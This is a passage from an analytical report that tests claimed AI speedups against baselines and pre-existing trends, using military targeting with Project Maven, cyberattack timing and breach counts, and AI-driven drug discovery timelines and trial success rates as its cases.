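| Condition | Time-sensitive targeting in Iraq, 2003 | 18th Airborne Corps with Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the task | Fleeting targets in an area about 500 by 700 miles, struck largely by diverting aircraft | Mainly artillery and missile fire |
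| Exercise or war | War | Exercises |
| Enemy | Hid among civilians and shot back | Practice targets, such as an inflatable tank in the open |
| Support staff outside the room | The rest of a centre of 1,966 people | Company engineers and others, number unpublished |
| Software other than AI | Early targeting software, maps and databases | One shared map and digital approvals |
| Accuracy | Unpublished | Unpublished for the exercises |

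Exercises and wars differ in the time each target takes as well as in the danger. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz 2003) describes how the 2003 team estimated the risk to civilians before a strike and chose weapons to reduce it. When the risk was high, the decision could go up to the secretary of defense. An exercise can simulate such approvals, but no real civilians are at risk. If the corps, with far fewer people, took as long per target as the 2003 team, that may be partly because it had less to check.

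Support staff make the largest difference to the ratio. The 2003 team worked with other planners in the centre before any attack went ahead, so those planners arguably count too. The corps also had outside help. Probasco's team saw company engineers working alongside the soldiers, teaching them the system and noting its faults, and at least 21 companies helped develop it. Other people operated the satellites and trained the computer-vision models. Counting everyone on one side and only the people in the room on the other produces a large ratio even when the technology is the same. For example, dividing the 1,966 people in the 2003 headquarters by the 25 in its cell gives a ratio of 79 to 1.

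Some of the gain would also come from software that involves no AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told an audience in 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts once spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cukor was probably speaking loosely, but if software had eliminated the collection time by putting all the data in one place, the same analysis would have taken 3% of the time, a 33-fold speedup without any AI.

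Joined-up data therefore confounds any comparison between Maven and 2003. Soldiers in the corps switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, which accidentally came close to separating the effect of AI from that of joined-up data. Comparing their output on days with the algorithms on and off would give a first idea of how much of the gain came from AI, though bad weather may have caused the drop in accuracy and also slowed the work in other ways.

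### Targets per hour

All but one of Maven's other ratios are smaller. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, a senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, a speedup of 2.7. The figure is one person's guess about his own work, but unlike the staff ratio, it compares the same person doing the same task.

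The estimate covers only the decision, and decisions probably did not limit the pace in 2003. At 30 an hour, one officer could have decided on all 842 quick-reaction missions of the invasion in 28 hours. If he had also rejected nine candidates for every one he approved, he would have needed about 280 of the 720 hours. Finding the targets, checking them and getting an aircraft overhead must have taken much more of the time, and faster decisions would not have shortened those steps.

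Army leaders hoped in 2024 that units could reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. In 2026, Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reported that Maven could already make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Officers spend no time on a software recommendation until they review it. At the rates in the officer's estimate, reviewing 1,000 an hour would take 13 officers with Maven or 34 without it.

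The exception is a figure from Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, who told a conference that a "digital target pass" had fallen from 743 minutes to under one minute. That is a speedup of more than 743 times, but the baseline is the corps's first Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2020, when an early version of the same system found the inflatable tank and passed its location to a Marine missile unit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco remark that this first test did not go especially well. StrategyPage reports that hitting a time-sensitive target in 2003 usually took around an hour, and often as little as 20 minutes, including the aircraft's flight. The prototype therefore took about 12 times as long as ordinary practice 17 years earlier. Cogbill's figure measures how much the developers improved their own system, and is weak evidence of how much faster that system is than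 the methods used before it.

### When two gains multiply

The largest claim about Maven's speed comes from the intelligence official, who attributed a tenfold gain to computer vision and a further fivefold gain to language models. CSIS takes these figures from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven.

Multiplying the two gains to get 50 is correct if the second came on top of the first and both apply to the whole task. A target that took 100 minutes would then take 10 minutes with computer vision and 2 with both.

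The answer is very different if each tool speeds up a separate part of the work. Suppose the 100 minutes consist of 60 spent searching images, 30 reading and writing reports, and 10 waiting for approval. Computer vision speeds up the search tenfold, to 6 minutes, and language models speed up the paperwork fivefold, also to 6 minutes, but the wait for approval is still 10. The total is 22 minutes, an overall speedup of about 4.5, which is smaller than the speedup from either tool on its own part.

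A third possibility is that both figures use unaided analysts as the baseline. Computer vision alone would save 90 of the 100 minutes, and language models alone would save 80. These savings must overlap by at least 70 minutes, since there are only 100 to save. If all 80 minutes are among the 90, adding language models to computer vision saves no more time and the speedup stays at 10. With less overlap, the speedup is higher and could exceed 50.

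CSIS describes the fivefold gain as coming on top of what computer vision "already provides", which suggests that the official meant the gains to be successive. This wording doesn't establish that anyone measured them that way, or which steps "targeting speed" includes. Until somebody times the whole process with both tools, the fiftyfold figure is only the product of two estimates.

### Correct targets per hour

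A rate of decisions means little without the share that were right. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven was about 60% accurate and human analysts 84%. Airwars wrote in 2026 that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain, and that snow, foliage and decoys also hinder it. The 30% figure is probably older than that, because Newswav credits it to US officials who had spoken to Bloomberg. CSIS says that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises, which is plausible given the progress in computer vision, but it gives no accuracy figure. The 60% figure is best read as a measure of Maven's past accuracy.

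It still shows how much accuracy can change a speedup. The calculation below combines the older accuracy figures with the officer's hourly rates and assumes, unrealistically, that he accepts every detection without checking it.

| | Decisions per hour | Accuracy | Correct per hour | Wrong per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst without Maven | 30 | 84% | 25 | 5 |
| With Maven | 80 | 60% | 48 | 32 |
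| With Maven in difficult terrain | 80 | 30% | 24 | 56 |

The speedup in correct decisions is 1.9 instead of 2.7, and wrong decisions rise more than sixfold. In difficult terrain, the officer would make slightly fewer correct decisions than he would unaided. Officers do check Maven's detections, so the true error rate should be lower. Those checks take time, which the estimate of 80 an hour may or may not include.

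The 2003 baseline also has an accuracy problem. Of the 156 time-sensitive missions, 102 were against targets linked to weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons after the invasion. Some of those missions may have hit real missiles or launchers. Even so, the cell's reputation as the most efficient in US history must rest mainly on its speed, and a team could match that speed without being right about its targets.

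### The gain with a smaller ratio

A defender of the claim can reply that it doesn't depend on the hundredfold ratio. Halving the staff of a targeting cell would be a large gain compared with what most office software achieves, and the corps may have done better than that.

| Baseline for 2003 | People | Ratio to the corps's 20 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | more than 2,000 | more than 100 |
| Whole air operations centre | 1,966 | 98 |
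| Targeting team, three shifts of 25 | 75 | 3.8 |
| Targeting team, two shifts of 25 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Targeting team, 25 in total | 25 | 1.25 |

The best available figure for the 2003 team is 25 people. The corps had 20 soldiers, which is 20% fewer, a ratio of 1.25. The higher ratios of 2.5 and 3.8 apply only if the 2003 team worked in shifts and the corps's 20 soldiers did not. If the 20 were also a single shift, the ratio is still 1.25.

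Joe O'Callaghan, the Army colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has claimed a smaller staff reduction than hundredfold. He said on a podcast that staff using Maven could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Economist. Planning such an operation is a different task from time-sensitive targeting, and much closer to what the whole air operations centre did. A tenth of the centre's staff would be about 200 people.

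Staff ratios also don't measure gains in access. Probasco writes that without Maven, the Army units that coordinate artillery and air support have no easy access to satellite data. If 20 soldiers in an ordinary corps headquarters can now do work that used to require a specialised team in the Air Force's main command post, more headquarters can do it, even if none of them needs fewer people than the specialists did.

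A small percentage reduction in staff also frees more people in a large organisation. The air operations centre nearly tripled its staff for the invasion, and only about 43% of them had formal training for that work. If Maven let the whole centre manage with 20% fewer people, the lowest estimate in the table, it would free about 390.

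## Trends that were already under way: cyberattacks

Attackers were getting faster for years before they had useful language models. Dividing an old figure by the newest one attributes that earlier progress to AI too, so the pre-AI trend is a better baseline than any single past year.

### Measuring a break in a trend

Statisticians call the standard method for this interrupted time series. Its simplest model is:

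y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

Here y is the measure, t is time, and T is the moment AI arrives. D is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The coefficient a is the level at time zero, b is the change per period before T, c is the jump at T, and d is the change in slope from then on.

Before T, D is 0, so the model reduces to a + bt. Extending this line past T gives the counterfactual, and the estimated effect of AI at time t is the difference between the model and this line, c + d(t − T). This requires that the trend is steady and that nothing else important changed at T. A comparison group without AI helps to check the second condition.

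Suppose the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation is 64 days in one year, then 32, 16 and 8 days in the next three. AI then arrives, and the average in the fifth year is 3 days.

| Baseline for the fifth year | Days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 64 | 21 |
| Last year before AI | 8 | 2.7 |
| Trend of halving every year | 4 | 1.3 |

Every figure except the 1.3 includes progress that would have happened without AI. One data point from after AI's arrival is not enough to tell whether AI caused a one-off jump or a steeper decline, so we cannot separate c from d.

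The result also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Halving is a constant-percentage decline, which fits the model if y is the logarithm of the number of days. A straight line from 64 to 8 falls by 18.7 days a year and predicts −11 days for the fifth year, which would mean exploitation 11 days before disclosure. The observed 3 days is two weeks later than that prediction, which would suggest that AI had slowed attackers down. The halving trend is clearly the better choice here because it passes through all four early figures, but real series rarely fit a trend so neatly.

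### Time to exploit

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculates an average "time to exploit" for software flaws, which is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack using the flaw. The number is negative if the attack came first. The figures below come from Security Buzz's *Cybercriminals Shave Exploitation Times to Record Lows* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

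| Period | Average days to exploit | Straight-line trend | Constant-percentage trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 | | |
| 2020–21 | 44 | | |
| 2021–22 | 32 | | |
| 2023 | 5 | 17 | 23 |
| 2024 | −1 | 6 | 18 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 | −4 | 15 |

AI's arrival is dated here to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Both trends run through the first and last figures from before that date, which is cruder than fitting a curve to all the earlier figures but easier to check. The midpoints of 2018–19 and 2021–22 are three years apart, so the decline is about 10 days a year in one trend and 20% a year in the other.

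The fall from 63 days to −7 cannot be expressed as a speedup factor, because dividing by a negative number of days makes no sense. The gap from the trend can still be measured in days. In 2025, exploitation came 3 days earlier than the straight line predicts and about 22 days earlier than the constant-percentage decline predicts. A constant-percentage decline never falls below zero, so it is a poor choice for a measure that can be negative.

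With either trend, most of the gap had opened by 2023. Exploitation that year came 12 days earlier than the straight line predicts, and that gap then shrank. It came 18 days earlier than the constant-percentage trend predicts, and that gap grew by only about 4 days over the next two years. Attackers' AI tools improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, so if AI were the main cause, the gap should have grown much more in those years.

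A change in the sample more likely explains much of the drop in 2023. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, the 2023 average is based on 138 flaws. Attackers exploited 97 of them as "zero-days", before a patch was available, and the other 41 afterwards. Information Security Buzz reports that the share of zero-days rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023.

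That shift alone can change the average substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and other flaws an average of 100 days after it. Raising the share of zero-days from 62% to 70% would cut the overall average from 26 days after the patch to 16, even if attackers became no faster at exploiting either kind. The greater share of zero-days may be a real change in what attackers do, but it isn't the same as working faster. Help Net Security says attackers also became quicker to exploit flaws that already had patches, so the mix doesn't fully explain the lower average.

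The dates are also rough. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* notes that victims and investigators often do not disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter, and that some dates in the sample are estimates. TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says* suggests that more attacks may have gone unnoticed in earlier years, and that faster patching has forced attackers to hurry. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary on Google's security forum, says that the zero-day count excludes products that their makers no longer support.

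The average can become more negative even if attackers are no faster. For a zero-day, the measure is the time attackers had before the vendor issued a patch, which grows if the vendor takes longer to notice the attacks or fix the flaw.

### When did AI arrive?

The calculation above dates AI's arrival to the end of 2022, when the first widely used chatbot appeared. That is the earliest reasonable date to expect an effect on most attackers. By 2025 many of them were using AI in some form. For example, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though that figure covers only the accounts one company caught.

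Evidence that attackers used AI is still weaker support for a claim of acceleration than evidence that AI changed the results of their attacks. In its review of more than 500,000 hours of investigations, Mandiant found malicious software that queried language models during attacks. But Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, wrote that the company did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. The best-supported date for agents that can carry out much of an attack by themselves is later still, as British officials date a marked rise in such attacks to September 2026.

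Changing the assumed date of AI's arrival can reverse the result. If that date is the start of 2025, the figures for 2023 and 2024 become part of the earlier trend. A straight line from 63 days in 2018–19 to −1 in 2024 falls by 11.6 days a year and reaches about −13 in 2025. The actual figure of −7 is 6 days later than that, but 3 days earlier than the projection from the trend that ended in 2022.

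The date has to come from evidence about when attackers adopted the tools, because an analyst who dates AI's arrival to the sharpest bend in the data will nearly always find an effect. If adoption was gradual, the analyst can replace D with the share of attackers using AI, rising from 0 to 1, but nobody has published a reliable series for it.

### From first entry to spread

CrowdStrike, another security company, reports "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes after first entry to move to another machine in the same network. Its annual *Global Threat Report* gives averages for criminal intrusions of 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025.

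| Baseline for 2025's 29 minutes | Minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 48 | 1.7 |
| 2021–22 trend, constant percentage | 53 | 1.8 |
| 2021–22 trend, straight line | 42 | 1.4 |
| 2021–24 trend, constant percentage | 38 | 1.3 |
| 2021–24 trend, straight line | 31 | 1.1 |

Intruders in 2025 were faster than every version of the trend predicts. If AI's arrival is dated to 2025, the difference is small, and a gap of two minutes from the straight line could easily be chance. The larger speedups of 1.4 and 1.8 are based on extrapolating from only two years of data, which is very little.

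Earlier figures would extend the trend but cover a different mix of attackers. CrowdStrike's average for all intruders rose from 4 hours 37 minutes in 2018 to 9 hours in 2019, which the company attributed to a larger share of criminals, who were slower than state hackers. Comparing 9 hours in 2019 with 29 minutes in 2025 would give a nearly 19-fold speedup, but much of it would come from the change in who was counted.

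The average also leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine. If defenders get better at stopping slow intruders, fast ones make up more of the sample, and the average falls even if no individual attacker speeds up. Mandiant, CrowdStrike and their competitors see mainly their own customers' incidents, and they sell protection against fast attacks. Their figures are still among the best available, but the companies choose which measures to publicise.

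The largest speedup that Mandiant reports has an explanation that doesn't involve AI. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and then pass the access to a second group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a more than 1,300-fold speedup. Kutscher attributes this to closer cooperation, with the first group increasingly installing the second group's software in advance, which removes the wait for a buyer. The second group may still take much longer than 22 seconds to act. In one case that Help Net Security describes, it took about 70 minutes. These hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025.

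Data theft was also already speeding up. Palo Alto Networks' *Today’s Attack Trends* (2024) reports that the median time from entry to theft in the company's own cases fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2023. If the median had kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would have reached about 11 hours by 2025. A reported median of 11 hours for 2025 would therefore match the existing trend, even though it would be about 4.4 times as fast as in 2023.

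### Counts that rise without more attacks

Claims about the number of attacks have the same problem with trends, and the counts behind them include only attacks that someone has detected and reported. A count can rise because defenders look harder, because the law requires more reports, or because investigators have more known flaws to match with attacks.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from another security vendor, counts 7 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2022, 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The 2025 count is 21 times the 2022 count and about twice the 2024 count. Whether it is above the earlier trend depends on the shape of that trend, which two earlier figures are too few to establish. The count more than tripled each year, on average, between 2022 and 2024. Continuing at that pace would have given 226 in 2025, so the actual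 count is about a third below that trend. A linear trend would have given 103, so the actual count is 42% above it.

Rapid7 also reports that the share of serious flaws confirmed as exploited rose from less than 0.1% to 0.8%. That share grew at least eightfold, while the number of exploited flaws grew 21-fold. The rest of the growth came from an increase in the number of serious flaws disclosed, perhaps up to 2.6 times as many.

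Reporting also affects the company's measure of speed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, a 1.7-fold speedup. That interval ends when officials add the flaw to the list, so quicker detection or paperwork would shorten it even if attackers kept the same pace.

Even counts by teams in the same company can differ. Mandiant counted 81 exploited zero-days in 2021. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gives Google's count as 106 in 2021 and 97 in 2023. Google's series fell by 8% over those two years, but someone who compared Mandiant's 81 with Google's 97 would report a 20% rise.

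AI is now making the disclosure problem worse. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November 2026 major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in a month. Defenders are doing much of this work. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had warned of a coming "patch wave", according to The Record. If attackers then exploit more of these newly known flaws before organisations install the patches, AI will have contributed to the rise in attacks, but partly by helping defenders find the flaws.

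### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (個人情報保護委員会), received 830 reports of data breaches caused by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026. Its table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives 166 for April, 163 for May, 185 for June, 212 for July, 235 for August and 303 for September. October's daily rate is about eight times the spring rate if the baseline is "fewer than 200 a month", and nine times if it is calculated from the exact spring figures. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 for the previous fiscal year, which ended in March.

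| Baseline | Reports per day | October's rate ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Previous fiscal year | 3.4 | 15 |
| April to June 2026 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| September 2026 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| April–September trend, either shape | about 11 | 4.6 to 4.7 |
| September's 33% growth repeated in October | 13.5 | 3.9 |

Reports were already rising before October, and that trend accounts for a good part of the ninefold increase. The remaining increase is still roughly four- to fivefold, compared with at most 1.8-fold for breakout time against its own trend. The straight-line and constant-percentage trends barely differ here because they are extended only one month.

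But one attack can lead to several reports. In a footnote to its table, the commission says that a contractor and its client may both report the same event. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the website Nippon.com, adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. On 13 November, an attack on a single information service, KARTE, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If all of them had reported it, that one attack would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the commission received between April and mid-October.

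The trend predicts about 180 reports for the first 16 days of October, but the table lists 830. A single attack on a provider could explain the entire excess if about 650 of its clients each filed a report, and the table can't rule this out. Of the October reports, 197 (24%) gave no figure for the number of people affected, compared with 3% in April. Many companies may have been waiting for a provider to tell them what had been stolen, or they may have had less time to investigate.

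Two other figures suggest that attacks did increase. The commission received 22 reports of breaches affecting more than a million people in those 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months. Some of the 22 may overlap, but they were too large to have come from small clients of one provider. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* describes a private survey by MM Research Institute that found 52 breaches at cloud-service providers in November, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer. The survey found only 237 breaches of all kinds that month, so it can't have counted KARTE's 2,200 affected companies separately. Attacks on providers therefore seem to have risen at least fivefold. Direct attacks on other companies may have fallen, and the survey's earlier totals for those would help show how attacks changed overall.

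Changes in reporting could account for some of the rise. Companies must report within three to five days of discovering a breach, so the October count reflects when they found breaches, some of which may have happened earlier. A deadline that applied all year would not cause a sudden jump, but news of other companies' losses may have prompted more firms to check their systems. October's figures are also preliminary. They omit finance and telecommunications firms, which report through other ministries, so the full count could be higher.

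The evidence that AI caused the surge is much weaker than the evidence that the surge happened. The commission's table doesn't mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* opens by describing many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", but later says only that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve such tools, and it gives no count of confirmed cases. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thinks attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in. *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어* (유, 2026) reports that South Korea's breach reports had also reached more than double the previous year's total by late November. The rise in both countries makes it less likely that the surge is only an artefact of Japanese reporting, but it doesn't single out AI as the cause, because any attack tool or newly exposed flaw could spread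 across borders.

### The British statement of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), has more direct grounds for crediting AI than the Japanese reports do. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used particular AI agent systems. Developers had built these systems for security teams to test their own defences. The NCSC named six of them and said they were faster and more exhaustive than people working without them, and cheap to run at scale.

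The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the officials as saying that the change was in "how quickly and persistently" attackers could work at low cost. Johnson also reports a CrowdStrike analyst's account of an agent that found and exploited a weakness at an Argentine healthcare organisation in 90 minutes, with only rudimentary instructions. That time is useful, but calculating a speedup would also require knowing how long a skilled person would have needed.

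The NCSC published no counts with its statement, so outsiders cannot compare the rise with an earlier trend. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an increase in total attacks. For example, if a country suffers 100 attacks a month and attackers switch tools, the number involving AI could rise tenfold, from 5 to 50, while the total stays the same.

Some switching of this kind would help to reconcile the statement with what British officials had said three weeks earlier. On 3 November they pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Alternatively, reports of the autumn's attacks may have taken time to arrive, or the officials may have been relying on older data. The NCSC also said that the agents are noisy and easy to detect, so they may make up a larger share of the attacks it hears about than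 of all attacks.

Britain has a series that could serve as a baseline. The NCSC handled 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. This 2.3-fold increase came a year before the rise the NCSC attributes to agents. The rate then held roughly steady at four a week into 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). A jump well above four a week from September 2026 would break from the recent trend, though the earlier doubling shows that this count can jump for other reasons. Monthly figures for incidents with and without traces of AI agents would show whether the agents had added attacks or mainly replaced older methods.

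## Best cases set against industry averages: drug discovery

Companies that use AI to find drugs usually compare their own programmes with an average for the whole industry. A programme may be fast because of AI, but it may also have had an easier target or better luck than most, and companies seldom publicise their slow ones.

### From target to approval

A drug programme starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target, then improve the best ones until one is good enough to become the "preclinical candidate". After safety tests in cells and animals, the candidate enters human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests its safety, Phase 2 tests for signs that it works in patients, and Phase 3 tests it in a larger group. Regulators then decide whether to approve it.

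*Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, a paper on cancer drugs, gives typical lengths for these stages.

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Discovery, up to a candidate | 4.5 |
| Preclinical tests | 1 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

Most reported speedups from AI are in discovery.

### Time to a candidate

Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company that uses AI to choose targets and design molecules, publishes some of the best-known figures. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives an average of 12 to 18 months from target discovery to a candidate, compared with 4.5 years for traditional methods, which makes it 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

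The 4.5-year figure is old. Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, a draft of its stock-market listing document, credits it to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. But the drug companies Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma used the same baseline in January 2020, when they announced that DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, had taken less than 12 months to discover, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The figure probably goes back to 2010, when researchers at Eli Lilly published a model of drug development with the same stage lengths as the table above. If so, the baseline describes the industry of the 2000s, and comparisons with it count any improvement since then as a gain from AI.

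The old baseline is unfair to Insilico in one respect. The 2010 model measures time from when a team has chosen its target, whereas Insilico's figure includes the time spent finding one.

Other companies, and Insilico itself, have used different baselines.

| Claim | Time with AI | Time without AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exscientia and Sumitomo, DSP-1181 | under 12 months | 4.5 years | over 4.5 |
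| Insilico, annual report | 12 to 18 months | 4.5 years | 3 to 4.5 |
| Insilico, July 2026 | 12 to 18 months | 2.5 to 4 years or more | 1.7 to 4 or more |
| Recursion, REC-1245 | 18 months | over 3 years (implied) | over 2 |
| Frost & Sullivan, AI in general | 2 to 3 years | 4 to 6 years | 1.3 to 3 |

The range of "2.5 to 4-plus years" comes from an announcement by Insilico Medicine, but its chief executive still used 4.5 years in an interview the same month. Recursion described the 18 months it took to find the cancer drug REC-1245 as more than twice as fast as the industry average. Insilico's best-known drug, rentosertib, also took about 18 months, a threefold speedup against the 4.5-year baseline.

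Frost & Sullivan's general figures, from the industry chapter of the same listing document, imply that AI roughly halves the time to a candidate and cuts the number of molecules that chemists have to make and test from about 5,000 to a few hundred. Since the time falls much less than the number of molecules, making and testing them can't have been the only slow part.

The end point matters as much as the baseline. The listing document's summary gives 18 months from the discovery of rentosertib's target to the first human trial. But *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, by Insilico's scientists, gives roughly 18 months from target discovery to the drug candidate, which still had to go through preclinical tests. Insilico's figure for reaching Phase 1 is under 30 months. The matching baseline for discovery and preclinical tests is 5.5 years, so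 the speedup is at least 2.2. With the baseline of three to six years in *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of clinical failures, the speedup is between 1.2 and 2.4. Dividing the 5.5 years to Phase 1 by the 18 months to a candidate would give 3.7, but that compares times to different end points.

An earlier milestone gives a far larger ratio. In 2019 Insilico reported that its software had delivered a "lead" compound against fibrosis (scarring) in 46 days. A lead is a promising molecule that chemists still have to improve. Dividing 4.5 years by 46 days gives a 36-fold speedup, but this compares part of a stage with the whole stage.

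### The fastest of many programmes

Comparing the fastest programme with a typical one shows a speedup even if AI has no effect. Suppose the typical ordinary programme takes 54 months to reach a candidate, and about two thirds of programmes take between 36 and 81 months, a factor of 1.5 either way. Insilico had 28 candidates by March 2026. Among 28 ordinary programmes, the fastest should fall about two standard deviations below the typical time, at 54 ÷ 1.5², or 24 months. It would therefore look 2.25 times as fast as the typical programme.

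Insilico's chief executive gives its record as nine months. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a time that short, but the sixfold speedup over the average overstates the gain, because the record is 2.7 times as fast as the expected best of 28 ordinary programmes.

The 12 to 18 months in the annual report is an average, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but it covers only programmes that produced a candidate. The company also has advantages besides AI over the average drugmaker. Medical Dialogues' *Insilico Says AI, China Research Model Cuts Drug Development Timeline* reports that Insilico tests and scales up its drugs in China, and credits both AI and the Chinese way of doing research for its speed. Chinese companies that work on similar targets without AI would therefore be a better baseline than a global average.

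### Best against best

Nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of Pfizer's COVID-19 pill Paxlovid, is a useful comparison because few people credit AI for its speed, though Pfizer did use computer modelling. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Pfizer began the drug's Phase 1 trial in February 2021, and American regulators authorised it for emergency use that December. Discovery and preclinical testing therefore took at most 13 months, and the whole process up to emergency authorisation took at most 23 months.

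| Programme | Start to Phase 1 | Speedup over 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Industry benchmark | 66 months | 1 |
| Rentosertib | under 30 months | over 2.2 |
| Nirmatrelvir | at most 13 months | at least 5 |

Pfizer had a large head start because nirmatrelvir blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to multiply, and the company had already designed molecules against the same enzyme in the SARS virus of 2003. Insilico had to choose a target for rentosertib that no approved drug for the same disease used. The pandemic also gave Pfizer money, willing volunteers and regulators who were in a hurry. Nirmatrelvir is no fairer as a baseline for rentosertib than the industry average, but it shows that a fivefold speedup is possible when a team has a well-understood target and doesn't have to wait for money, volunteers or regulators.

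### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

Finding a drug candidate faster is worth less if the candidate is more likely to fail. The most cited evidence on failure rates is a 2024 analysis in *Drug Discovery Today* by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group. They searched the programmes of more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. They defined "AI-discovered" broadly. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, the definition covered small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had discovered, old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and compounds aimed at targets that AI had discovered.

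The historical rates below come from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

| | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | about 40% |

These are exact binomial intervals. For Phase 2, the lower limit is the success rate p at which four or more successes in ten trials would have a probability of only 2.5%:

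Σ (k = 4 to 10) C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

The solution, p = 0.12, is the lower limit. The upper limit, 0.74, is the rate at which four or fewer successes would be equally unlikely. The Phase 2 result is therefore compatible with AI-discovered drugs succeeding less than a third as often as others, or nearly twice as often. "In line with the industry" is a fair description of the 40%, but the sample is too small to show that the true rates are similar.

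The Phase 1 result is stronger, since even the lower limit is above the historical range. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 depends mainly on the properties of the molecule, such as how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules with favorable properties. Phase 2 depends on whether acting on the target helps patients, which is a question of biology rather than molecular design.

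If AI had raised the Phase 1 success rate to 88% and left the Phase 2 rate at 40%, 35% of drugs entering trials would get through both phases, compared with 16% to 26% historically. That would be a substantial gain. For the same number of drugs entering trials, 1.3 to 2.2 times as many would reach Phase 3.

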